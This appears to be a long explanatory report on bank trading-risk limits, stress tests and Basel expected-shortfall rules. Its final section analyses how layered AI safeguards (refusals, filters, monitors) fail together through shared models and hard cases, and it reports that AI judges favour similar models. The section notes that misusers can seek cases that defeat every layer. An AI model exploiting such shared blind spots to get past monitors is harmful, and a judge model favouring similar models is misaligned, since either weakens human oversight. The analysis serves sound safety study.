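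Both banks had measures that pointed to the danger, but managers did not act on them in time. These cases are therefore good evidence that a limit needs someone with the power to enforce it, but they do little to discredit scenario calculations. Neither bank's losses came from many desks failing together. UBS's experience before 2008 is stronger evidence against such calculations, because its stress tests greatly understated its losses.

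Banks can also raise a limit when it starts to bind. Goldman Sachs exceeded its internal VaR limits 16 times in six months of volatile markets and temporarily raised its firm-wide limit, according to *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*. Raising the limit may have been sensible, since VaR rises with volatility even when positions stay the same, and the bank made more than $100 million on 40 days in that period. A scenario limit would give managers less reason to make such exceptions, because breaching it usually means positions have changed.

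It remains unclear whether stress limits reduce losses, and the mixed results in the supervisors' 2008 survey do not settle the question. A fair test would compare similar desks with and without stress limits through the same crisis, but banks do not publish the records needed to do this.

### The Federal Reserve's capital test

A supervisor's stress test has a different purpose from a desk limit. The Federal Reserve tests whether a whole bank, including its loans, would have enough capital left after a severe recession, projecting both income and losses for a little over two years. A desk limit concerns only what the desk's current positions could lose, and a desk that breaches it should cut those positions or seek approval. A bank that falls short of its capital requirement faces restrictions on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital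 requirements for large banks* explains.

The test sets one part of that requirement, the stress capital buffer. The Levy Economics Institute gives the formula as

buffer = max( largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends, 2.5% )

The capital ratio is roughly shareholders' equity divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets given more weight. If the ratio would fall by 2.8 percentage points and a year of dividends is worth 0.6 points, the buffer is their sum, 3.4%. If the ratio would fall by 1.6 points instead, the sum is only 2.2%, so the 2.5% minimum applies.

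In the 2026 test, 32 banks had combined losses of nearly $708 billion, and their overall capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Every bank stayed above the 4.5% minimum. The 1.6-point fall was smaller than in 2025, even though share prices and commercial property prices fell further in the new scenario. The Federal Reserve attributes the better result mainly to higher projected interest income, which outweighed larger loan losses. The two years' results are not fully comparable because the 2025 test covered only 22 banks.

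Income can therefore hide a growing trading loss in a capital test. Suppose a bank's trading desks would lose 100 in last year's scenario and 150 in this year's, while its projected income rises by 60. The bank's result improves by 10 even though its desks have become more dangerous. Offsetting losses with income is reasonable when judging whether a bank could survive, but it is a poor way to control trading desks.

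Banks with large trading operations also face a global market shock in the test, a sudden set of price moves applied to their positions. In 2024, Goldman Sachs' simulated trading and counterparty losses wiped out its revenue, according to *Trading losses cancel out Goldman’s revenue in 2024 stress test* (2024). It did worst among the banks that faced both a market shock and a counterparty default.

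On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to change the test, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The fullest account is by 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The main changes are:

- The Federal Reserve will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models.
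- Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.
- From 2028, each bank's buffer will use the average of its two most recent test results.

The Federal Reserve expects these changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. In February 2026, the board decided to leave banks' existing buffers unchanged until 2027, when it can use models that take account of public comments.

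The second market shock should make it harder for a bank to pass by holding positions that happen to do well in one scenario. But the test still assumes that the two scenarios don't happen together. If A and B were the two shocks, desks X and Y would together lose 70 in each, and the test would count a loss of 70 even though the desks' worst losses total 120.

Averaging could slow the response to a growing risk. Leaving aside dividends and the minimum, if a bank's projected fall in capital rose from 1.6 points to 2.8, its buffer would first rise to only 2.2. It would reach 2.8 a year later if the next test gave the same result. The Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging currently raises buffers, because results have been improving and the average includes the older, worse one. This kind of delay would be much more serious for a desk limit, since traders can change their positions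 in a day.

Public comment may help correct errors in the models, which is why the banks' trade groups welcomed it, but it also gives banks more time to prepare. Under the 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October and final ones by 15 February (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The 2026 test started from capital ratios at the end of 2025, and its final scenarios were substantially similar to the October drafts (Federal Reserve, 2026). On a similar timetable, a bank would have about eleven weeks between the draft and the end of the year to sell securities that do badly in the draft scenarios. If many banks did so, they could end up holding the same securities, which would add to crowding.

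Michael Barr, the only board member who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, reportedly wants the Fed to stop setting capital requirements with a test he considers increasingly hollow, and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. His proposal would make it harder for banks to prepare for a known scenario, but it would also make their capital requirements less predictable. A bank faces the same trade-off when it sets limits for its own trading desks. Traders can plan around a scenario they know, so the bank needs to change some scenarios without notice, but it can hardly hold a desk to a limit that the desk cannot calculate.

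## Expected shortfall limits and the Basel trading rules

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Unlike VaR, it takes into account the size of extreme losses. The Basel Committee has built its current capital rules for trading around ES, and those rules also restrict how much credit a bank gets for diversification. For a bank like the one with ten desks, that restriction matters more than the switch from VaR to ES.

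### The two bonds again

In symbols, ES at level α is the average of the VaRs at every level beyond α:

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, from u = α to u = 1

Each of the two bonds in the earlier example has a 4% chance of losing 100, so its 95% VaR is zero. Its worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it loses nothing. Its ES is the average loss over those cases, which is four-fifths of 100, or 80.

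If the defaults are independent, both bonds default in 0.16% of cases and exactly one defaults in 7.68%. The worst 5% of cases therefore consist of 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, for an average loss of 103.2.

| | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Two bonds, independent defaults | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two bonds that always default together | 0 | 160 |

Unlike its VaR, the pair's ES behaves as a risk manager would want. It is well below the sum of 160 when the bonds diversify each other and equals it when they don't.

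### Desk limits that add up to the firm's limit

A firm's ES can never exceed the sum of its desks' ES, whatever the dependence between them. Mathematicians call this property subadditivity. To see why it holds, suppose a bank has 1,000 days of results for its desks and looks at the worst 5%, or 50 days:

1. The firm's ES is its average loss over the firm's own 50 worst days.
2. Each desk's average loss over those 50 days is at most its average over its own 50 worst days, since no other 50 days have a higher average.
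3. Adding up the desks, the firm's ES is at most the sum of the desks' ES.

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath made subadditivity one of their four requirements for a sensible risk measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). One reason was that, with a subadditive measure, a manager can divide a total risk limit among desks, let each desk watch its own share, and know that the firm will stay within the total.

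For the ten-desk bank, ten ES limits of 10 therefore keep the firm's ES at or below 100 under any correlation and any copula, provided all the desks use the same confidence level, time horizon and set of days. With ten VaR limits of 10, however, an unfavourable copula could in principle raise the firm's VaR to about 115, even if each desk's results were normal.

This protection leaves much of the firm's limit unused. At a correlation of 0.2, ten desks at their limits of 10 use only 53 of the firm's 100, as with VaR. A bank that wants to use the rest has to rely on correlation again.

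### Errors that survive the change of measure

Subadditivity concerns how the desks' losses combine, so it doesn't correct errors in each desk's own loss distribution. UBS's super-senior tranches had barely moved in price, so a desk that estimated ES from their price history would have reported almost no risk, as it did with VaR. If ten desks each underestimate their ES by half, they can report a total of 100 when the true total is 200. Many firms in the supervisors' 2009 review admitted that VaR from a short history gave loss estimates too small for setting capital, and ES from the same history has the same flaw.

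ES also gives credit for diversification, and the accuracy of that credit depends on how well the bank estimates the dependence between losses. In the example of the bank whose ten desks each hold one bond with a 4% chance of default, each desk now reports a 95% ES of 80, a clear improvement on a VaR of zero, and the ten figures add up to 800. If the bank assumes that the defaults are independent, it calculates a firm-wide ES of 213. If the bonds in fact always default together, the true figure is 800. A bank that had seen only scattered defaults in good years could easily assume independence, and would then underestimate its ES by almost three-quarters.

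Switching from a 99% VaR to a 97.5% ES makes little difference for ordinary trading positions. If results are normally distributed, the ES is 2.34 standard deviations and the VaR is 2.33. The square-root formula also works for ES when the desks' results are jointly normal with zero mean, so the ten-desk bank could replace every VaR with an ES and keep desk limits of about 18.9, a firm-wide total of 100 and a gap of 89. If results followed a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the ES would be about 7% larger than the VaR. That difference is small compared with the errors of 2007 and 2008, when actual 1-in-100 losses at four large US banks grew at least fivefold.

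To protect itself against a crisis, a bank therefore has to estimate ES from crisis data and discount some of the diversification benefit still in the estimate, and the Basel rules require both.

### Measuring the loss in a bad year

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out how a bank with approved models calculates its capital for market risk. The bank must calculate a 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) every day, for all its approved desks together and for each desk separately. It must base this figure on what its current positions would lose in a period of stress, using the worst 12 months for its portfolio in a record going back at least to 2007. It must review the choice of period at least every quarter.

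Some of today's instruments didn't exist in 2008, so the bank first calculates stressed ES from a reduced set of prices and rates that have a long enough history. It then scales up the result:

ES = stressed ES, reduced set × max( current ES, full set / current ES, reduced set; 1 )

Suppose the full set gives an ES of 50 on the latest year's data and the reduced set gives 40. The reduced set accounts for 80% of the full figure, above the required minimum of 75%. If the reduced set gives 80 in the stress year, the bank's stressed ES is 80 × 50/40, or 100.

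Because every price in the calculation comes from the same 12 months, the estimate includes the correlations of that year. This is an advantage over using a correlation from the past 500 days. But the scaling step relies on current data, and a new product whose price has barely moved adds almost nothing to the ratio. The Basel rules treat securitisations such as CDOs, the most notorious case, separately and exclude them from banks' own models.

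A single stress year can also hide risk, as a single stress scenario can. For example, a bank's share positions might have an ES of 60 on 2008 data and 30 on 2022 data, while its interest-rate positions have 25 and 50. The sum is 85 for 2008 and 80 for 2022, so the bank would use 2008. A crisis that combined the worst of both years would give 110.

### Allowing for slow sales

The Basel Committee also assigns each type of risk a liquidity horizon of 10 to 120 days, a rough allowance for how long a bank might need to sell or hedge its positions. The horizon is 10 days for large companies' shares and dollar interest rates, 40 days for the extra yield on investment-grade corporate bonds, 60 days for the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds, and 120 days for the volatility of these extra yields.

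The bank starts with the ES of its whole portfolio over ten days, then adds a term for each longer horizon that counts only the risks still on the books:

ES = √( ES₁² + Σⱼ ESⱼ² × (LHⱼ − LHⱼ₋₁) / 10 ), for j = 2 to 5

ES₁ is the ten-day ES for all risks, and ESⱼ is the ten-day ES for risks with a horizon of at least LHⱼ. The five horizons are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 days. Risky corporate bonds have a 60-day horizon, so a position with a ten-day ES of 10 also has terms for the steps from 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60 days. Its total ES is √(100 + 100 + 200 + 200), or 24.5.

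Suppose the bank hedges those bonds by short-selling shares in large companies, and this halves the combined ten-day ES to 5. The shares have a ten-day horizon, so they drop out of the later terms. The total becomes √(25 + 500), or 22.9, only about 6% less than without the hedge. The formula removes most of the credit for a hedge between easily sold and hard-to-sell assets. That seems sensible after UBS's experience, though it penalises a bank that would keep the hedge until it had sold the bonds.

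Scaling by the square root of time assumes that price changes in one ten-day period are unrelated to those in the next. If prices kept falling at the same rate, the bank's 60-day loss would be six times its ten-day loss instead of 2.45 times. Forced selling can produce such a trend. In August 2007, the simulated quantitative strategy lost money three days in a row, each time for much the same reason.

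### Half the credit for diversification

The most direct treatment of correlation comes when the bank combines its types of risk. The Basel Committee names five risk classes: interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. The bank calculates one ES for everything together, using whatever correlations its model produces. It then calculates an ES for each class while holding the other classes constant, and adds the five results. The requirement is the average of the two totals:

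requirement = 0.5 × diversified ES + 0.5 × sum of the five separate ES

If the diversified ES is 100 and the five separate figures add up to 180, the requirement is 140. Diversification reduces the total by 80 in the bank's model but by only 40 under the rule.

Supervisors chose the weight of 0.5 rather than deriving it from data, but it can be translated into a correlation. If each of the five classes contributes 36 and the square-root formula applies, a total of 100 implies a correlation of 0.14 between any two classes, and a total of 140 implies about 0.51. The second figure is close to the correlations that studies found between stock markets in the crises of 1997 and 2008. If the correlation rose to one, the ES would be 180, and the requirement of 140 would be 40 too low.

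A multiplier covers some of that. Capital for approved desks is at least 1.5 times the recent average of this requirement, so a steady 140 becomes 210 before other charges. The multiplier rises to as much as 2 if the bank's backtesting results are poor. But the multiplier has to cover every kind of model error, including wrong volatility estimates, so only part of it can count as protection against correlation.

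Within each class, the bank can still use its own correlations without constraint. Ten desks that all trade shares fall into a single class, so their diversified and "undiversified" ES are equal, and averaging the two changes nothing. In August 2007, Morgan Stanley lost $390 million in one day, probably within its equity class. Averaging its VaR of $87 million with the $150 million sum of the VaR's parts would have given about $119 million.

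For prices too rarely traded to model, each risk gets its own stress scenario, and the bank must assume the maximum possible loss if its supervisor accepts no scenario. The Basel Committee prescribes how most of these losses combine:

total = √( (0.6 × Σ Lₖ)² + (1 − 0.6²) × Σ Lₖ² )

Here Lₖ is the scenario loss for risk k. The formula is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.36 between every pair of risks. Ten losses of 10 combine to 65, compared with 32 if they were independent and 100 if the bank added them. A bank cannot lower this correlation by estimating it from a calmer period, but it may assume zero correlation for risks specific to one company if it can justify that to its supervisor.

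The committee kept VaR for the separate default risk charge, measured at the 99.9% level over one year. The longer horizon greatly increases VaR for the desk with 61 bonds, each with a 4% annual chance of default. Its one-day 99% VaR was zero, but its one-year 99.9% VaR is 800, the loss from eight defaults, if defaults are independent. The Basel model must also include common factors and correlations based on at least ten years of data, including a period of stress, which would raise the figure further. The committee concedes that nobody can backtest such a model directly, because a 1-in-1,000-year loss leaves too few observations, and it tells banks to rely on stress tests and other indirect checks.

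### Using the same idea for desks

The Basel calculation determines how much capital a bank must hold. It doesn't restrict how much a desk may trade, and a bank can meet the requirement whatever its desk limits add up to. But the bank must already calculate ES for each approved desk, so it could apply the same averaging to its limit hierarchy.

Suppose the ten-desk bank's board caps the average of the diversified ES and the simple sum at 100. With a correlation of 0.2, a desk limit of v gives a diversified figure of 5.29v and a sum of 10v. Their average is 7.65v, so each desk gets a limit of 13.1.

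| Credit for diversification | Limit for each desk | Firm's ES at correlation 0.2 | Firm's ES at correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18.9 | 100 | 189 |
| Half | 13.1 | 69 | 131 |
| None | 10 | 53 | 100 |

Half credit cuts the possible overshoot from 89 to 31 and leaves 31 of the board's 100 unused in normal conditions. In Bräuning and colleagues' data, the median desk used only about a quarter of its VaR limit, so losing that room would probably constrain few desks on an ordinary day. The table assumes constant volatility, so a bank would need stressed data here too.

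### How accurately can a bank estimate ES?

Critics of ES rightly object that its estimates are erratic because they depend on the few largest losses in the data. How serious this problem is depends on which VaR is used for comparison. The next table gives approximate standard errors as a share of the true value, from the usual large-sample formulas, for a bank that estimates each measure directly from 500 independent days of data.

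| Distribution of results | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7% | 6% |
| Student t, four degrees of freedom | 14% | 14% |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 17% | 20% |

At the 97.5% confidence level Basel uses, expected shortfall (ES) is about as precise as the 99% VaR it replaced, unless the tails are very fat. The lower confidence level helps because it puts 12 or 13 of 500 daily observations in the tail, compared with five at 99%.

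The Basel stress period makes this problem worse because it lasts only twelve months. That is about 250 trading days, or 25 separate ten-day periods, and the worst 2.5% of 25 periods is less than one period. Banks may use overlapping periods, but the extra observations add little information. The stressed ES of a large bank can therefore depend mainly on one or two ten-day periods of severe losses. A quiet sample is still no safer, since it gives a precise estimate of losses in calm markets rather than in a crisis.

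### Checking ES against results

A test of VaR only has to count exceedances, but ES is an average, so a test of it also has to use the size of the losses. A correct 97.5% VaR is exceeded on about six days a year. Suppose the bank's ES is 100 and the losses on those six days average 130. If results are normally distributed, that average is about five standard errors too high, and the model is almost certainly wrong. If they follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, the average is less than two standard errors too high and could be bad luck, so the test is weakest for fat-tailed positions, where it is most needed.

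Comparing ES forecasts also poses a theoretical difficulty. Squared error can be used to rank forecasts of an average because the true average has the lowest expected squared error. Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no score works this way for ES alone, which some people took to mean that ES could not be backtested. Later work weakened this objection by finding scores that rank forecasts of VaR and ES together.

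The Basel Committee avoided the problem by setting capital with ES and backtesting the same model's 99% VaR. The backtest detects a model with the wrong volatility, but a model can still pass if it predicts the frequency of large losses correctly but not their size. Banks must also backtest each desk that uses a model, which should give supervisors the kind of desk records that nobody has published for 2007 and 2008.

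### The case for keeping VaR

The best-known defence of VaR, from Daníelsson and colleagues, is that it rarely violates subadditivity in practice. For desks that trade shares or currencies outright, the theoretical advantage of ES then matters little, and a bank may reasonably prefer VaR because it is easier to test and explain.

The defence is weaker for desks that can choose how their losses are distributed. Suppose a trader sells insurance that loses 500 on 0.9% of days and nothing on the others. The 99% VaR is zero, so the trader could sell any amount without breaching a VaR limit. The 97.5% ES is 500 × 0.9/2.5, or 180. A desk under a VaR limit has a reason to look for such trades, and an ES limit removes much of that incentive.

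An expected shortfall (ES) limit can still allow large, rare losses. If a position lost 500 about once in ten years, or on 0.04% of days, its ES would be only 8. A desk with an ES limit of 80 could then hold ten such positions, and would lose 5,000 if they all failed on the same day. Banks still need stress limits and caps on gross size for risks that rare.

### Do the rules give too little credit?

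Banks argue that regulators have overcorrected. *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) makes this case for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a derivatives trade body. ISDA surveyed the eight US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system about the US rules proposed in March 2026. The banks' capital for market risk would rise by about 89% if they used the standardised approach for everything, and about 30% if they used their own models wherever they currently have approval.

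Desks without approved models use the standardised approach. Supervisors set the correlations within each risk class, and the bank then adds up the results for each class, as if their losses always coincided. In the Basel version, the bank repeats the calculation with correlations raised by a quarter and again with lower ones, and uses the highest result. Raising a correlation of 0.2 by a quarter gives 0.25, a much smaller increase than the rise from 0.20 to 0.53 in Hong Kong's average correlation with other stock markets in 1997.

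ISDA wants a correlation of 0.5 between risk classes. It estimates that this would cut risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements, by $92 billion if banks used the standardised approach throughout, or by $22 billion if they kept their approved models.

The request is less extreme than it may sound. For five classes of 36 each, a correlation of 0.5 gives a total of 139, close to the 140 that the Basel average gives a bank with its own model. That correlation is far above the near-zero correlations implied by Goldman Sachs's published VaRs. Assuming that all five classes suffer their worst losses together seems too harsh for a bank that owns Treasuries, at least in a crisis like 2008.

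ISDA's other evidence is less convincing. It points out that these eight banks survived the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the main problem was a shortage of buyers and sellers in markets. But the Federal Reserve bought enormous quantities of Treasuries in March 2020, so the banks' survival is weak evidence of how much their desks would have lost without help. The survey also comes from firms that would benefit from lower requirements. Together, ISDA's recommendations would eliminate the 30% increase.

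Regulators' estimate is lower. They estimate that risk-weighted assets for market risk would rise about 21% at nine large banks, from $453 billion to $546 billion, according to figures reproduced in Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026).

### The US proposal

The three US banking regulators issued their proposal on 19 March 2026 and withdrew a stricter version from 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026) describes the change from VaR to an ES-based measure as a better way to account for tail risk. A bank would need approval for each trading desk where it wants to use its own models. Each desk would have to pass a backtest and a second test, which compares the profits and losses its model explains with those the desk actually made. For the first three years, failing the second test would not automatically raise the bank's capital requirement.

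The US proposal would give banks more credit for diversification than the Basel rules in one respect. Under the Basel rules, a bank adds the capital requirement for its modelled desks to the requirement for its other desks, so if these are 100 and 80, it needs 180. The US proposal would reduce that total to reflect diversification between the two groups (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Bank Regulatory Capital*, 2026).

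There is a fair argument for giving credit for diversification between desks with approved models and desks without them. If one desk owns a bond, another has sold the same bond short, and only one of them has an approved model, adding their capital charges makes the bank hold capital twice for a combined position with almost no risk. But some desks lack approval because their models failed the tests, and giving credit for diversification with those desks means relying on an offset that the bank has not managed to model well.

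The proposal also omits the Basel output floor for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. The Basel floor keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of the amount given by the standardised approaches. On ISDA's figures, market risk capital would be 1.30 times its present level with approved models and 1.89 times under the standardised approach, so the modelled figure would be 69% of the standardised one. A 72.5% floor applied to market risk alone would therefore have raised the modelled figure slightly.

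Banks could end up with less capital overall even if the new rule improves how they measure trading risk and raises their requirements for market risk. Sullivan & Cromwell report that the regulators expect changes to the Federal Reserve's stress test to lower the requirement for trading losses by roughly as much as the new rule raises it. Combined with a lower surcharge for the eight banks in ISDA's survey, the changes would reduce large banks' total requirement by about 4.8%.

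### When the rules take effect

The US rule was still a proposal in the first week of December 2026. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, puts the vote on 10 December. The March proposal named no starting date, and ISDA and two other trade bodies have asked for one no earlier than 1 January 2028. Until a final rule takes effect, US banks calculate their market risk capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

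The European Union has written the ES calculation into its Capital Requirements Regulation, but the European Commission has twice postponed using it to set capital requirements, the second time in 2025, to 1 January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority chose the same date for most of the Basel package. In July 2025 it proposed delaying the part that covers banks' own trading models by another year, to 1 January 2028. Both authorities took the United States into account, because a bank that must hold more capital than its American rivals against the same trades will tend to lose business to them.

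## Whether AI safeguards fail together

Companies that develop AI systems also rely on several protections that should not all fail at once. A developer might train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type, and monitor what the chatbot writes. Each safeguard misses some harmful cases, and the developer counts on the others to catch them, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

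If three safeguards each miss 5% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, a harmful case gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If they all miss the same cases, the probability is 1 in 20, and two of the three add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers like these without stating what a layer is worth.

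### Common-cause failure

Two backup pumps in a power station can both stop because they share an electricity supply. This is a common-cause failure, in which several protections fail for the same reason. The nuclear industry led the study of such failures, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guidance on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that when a plant has a deficiency, much of the added risk often comes from a greater potential for common-cause failure.

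The usual model of joint failures comes from an engineer named Fleming. It assumes that a share β (the beta factor) of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest are independent. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

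Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, carry the model over to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their version, the chance that k reviewers all miss a fault is

joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

Here c is the probability of a common-cause miss, and q is the probability that a safeguard misses the fault without a common cause. If each of three safeguards misses 5% of cases and β is 10%, c is 0.5% and q is about 4.5%. All three then miss the same case about 0.51% of the time, or 1 in 196.

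| Share of misses from a common cause | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 196 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| 100% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

A common-cause share of 1% makes the three-layer system five times as likely to fail. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, argues more generally that a small common cause can account for most of the combined failure rate when the separate failure rates are low.

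At a share of 10%, a fourth layer adds almost no protection because it cannot reduce the 0.5% of cases that defeat every layer, which Ghanem and Al-Bander treat as a floor. In their model, one reviewer unaffected by the common cause does better than any number of reviewers affected by it.

### How far the comparison with banks goes

Banks and AI developers can make the same mistake. They measure each part separately, assume the parts will not fail together, and lower their risk estimates based on that assumption without testing it in the conditions that matter most.

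Correlation has a much larger effect in the safeguard example, however, because the miss rates of independent layers multiply, while desk losses add up. Full correlation raised the ten-desk bank's VaR from 100 to 189, a factor of 1.9, but full dependence raises the joint miss rate of three layers by a factor of 400.

Slight dependence does far more damage to layered safeguards than to a bank's diversification. In the example, a common-cause share of 10% corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.1 between any two layers' misses, which a risk manager would welcome between trading desks. If the correlation between ten desks rose from zero to 0.1, the bank's VaR would increase by 38%. The same change makes the three layers' joint miss rate about 40 times as high.

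Each safeguard's miss rate can also rise, much as an asset's volatility can. If users start sending unfamiliar kinds of request and the miss rate of each of three layers doubles from 5% to 10%, the joint miss rate rises eightfold, from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 1,000, even if the layers remain independent.

A bank's market losses mostly come from events that nobody designed to hurt it. But people who want to misuse an AI system can look for cases that every layer misses and reuse any they find. A rate of 1 in 8,000 for typical harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined misuser would succeed.

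Developers also get less feedback from failures. A bank knows by the evening how much its desks have lost, but a developer may never learn about a joint miss, because no safeguard flagged it. But a developer can create test cases, whereas a bank gets only about 250 trading days a year and would need 96 years to collect 24,000, a figure used again below.

### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Many safeguards are themselves AI models, and they may share much with the system they protect. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the base model, alignment data, software tools, filters and computers as possible shared components. If a developer builds its chatbot, input filter and output monitor from one base model, all three have the same blind spots. If several developers use the same base models or training data, a case that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat the others' too, much as losses spread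 among quantitative funds that held similar positions.

Using models from different companies may not remove the overlap in their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the models have similar designs and learned from overlapping parts of the internet, and that their developers used human feedback in similar ways.

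Those correlations overstate how many mistakes the models share. If two forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both forecasts miss the outcome by 0.5 in the same direction on every toss. The errors are perfectly correlated, although neither forecaster has made a mistake.

Safeguards can also fail together when they share no components, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that each of three safeguards misses 1% of the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones. Each safeguard then misses 5% of harmful cases overall. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, all three miss about 1 harmful case in 145. A misuser who sends only hard cases gets past all three about 1 time in 15.

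Differences in how hard cases are can make safeguards fail together, much as random volatility made the desks' extreme losses cluster without any change in correlation. This also limits what a developer can gain by replacing shared components, since a filter from another company may fail on the same hard cases.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone built safeguards from language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If the programs fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong.

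*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

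The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities failed together. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line by checking an angle. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The error is easy to make, and the students made it without copying each other.

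Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single small problem and did not show that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and the two responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common error was again geometric, with many programs using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

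Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible sets of three. No set failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

Ron and colleagues regard this as strong support for N-version programming. It is good evidence that voting removes mistakes made by only one program, but voting fell well short of its theoretical benefit. Their figures imply that sets of three independent programs would have averaged about 0.3 failures each. The actual average was over 400 times as high because the programs did not fail independently.

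Voting among AI-written programs helps more when the programs come from different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

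### Shared errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from over 350 models to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a public ranking with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger ranking run by the company HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

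On HuggingFace, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for two models with the same basic design. On Helm, it was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher for two models from the same company. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

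These percentages are not joint miss rates, because Kim and colleagues' main measure counts only cases where both answers are already wrong. A filter can only block or allow a request, so two filters that miss the same harmful request have necessarily given the same wrong answer. The useful figure for filters is therefore how often both miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to what a developer needs:

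CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracy, if their errors were independent. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

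One study sorted 130 AI models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other. When nine models judged the answers of others, they favoured models similar to themselves, even after the study accounted for those models' accuracy. A developer that uses one AI model to check another may therefore get the most lenient verdict from the judge most similar to the model being checked.

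Both studies may overstate how alike good models are if some of the tests' official answers are wrong. On those questions, the most accurate models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of the trend, but they did not establish its cause.

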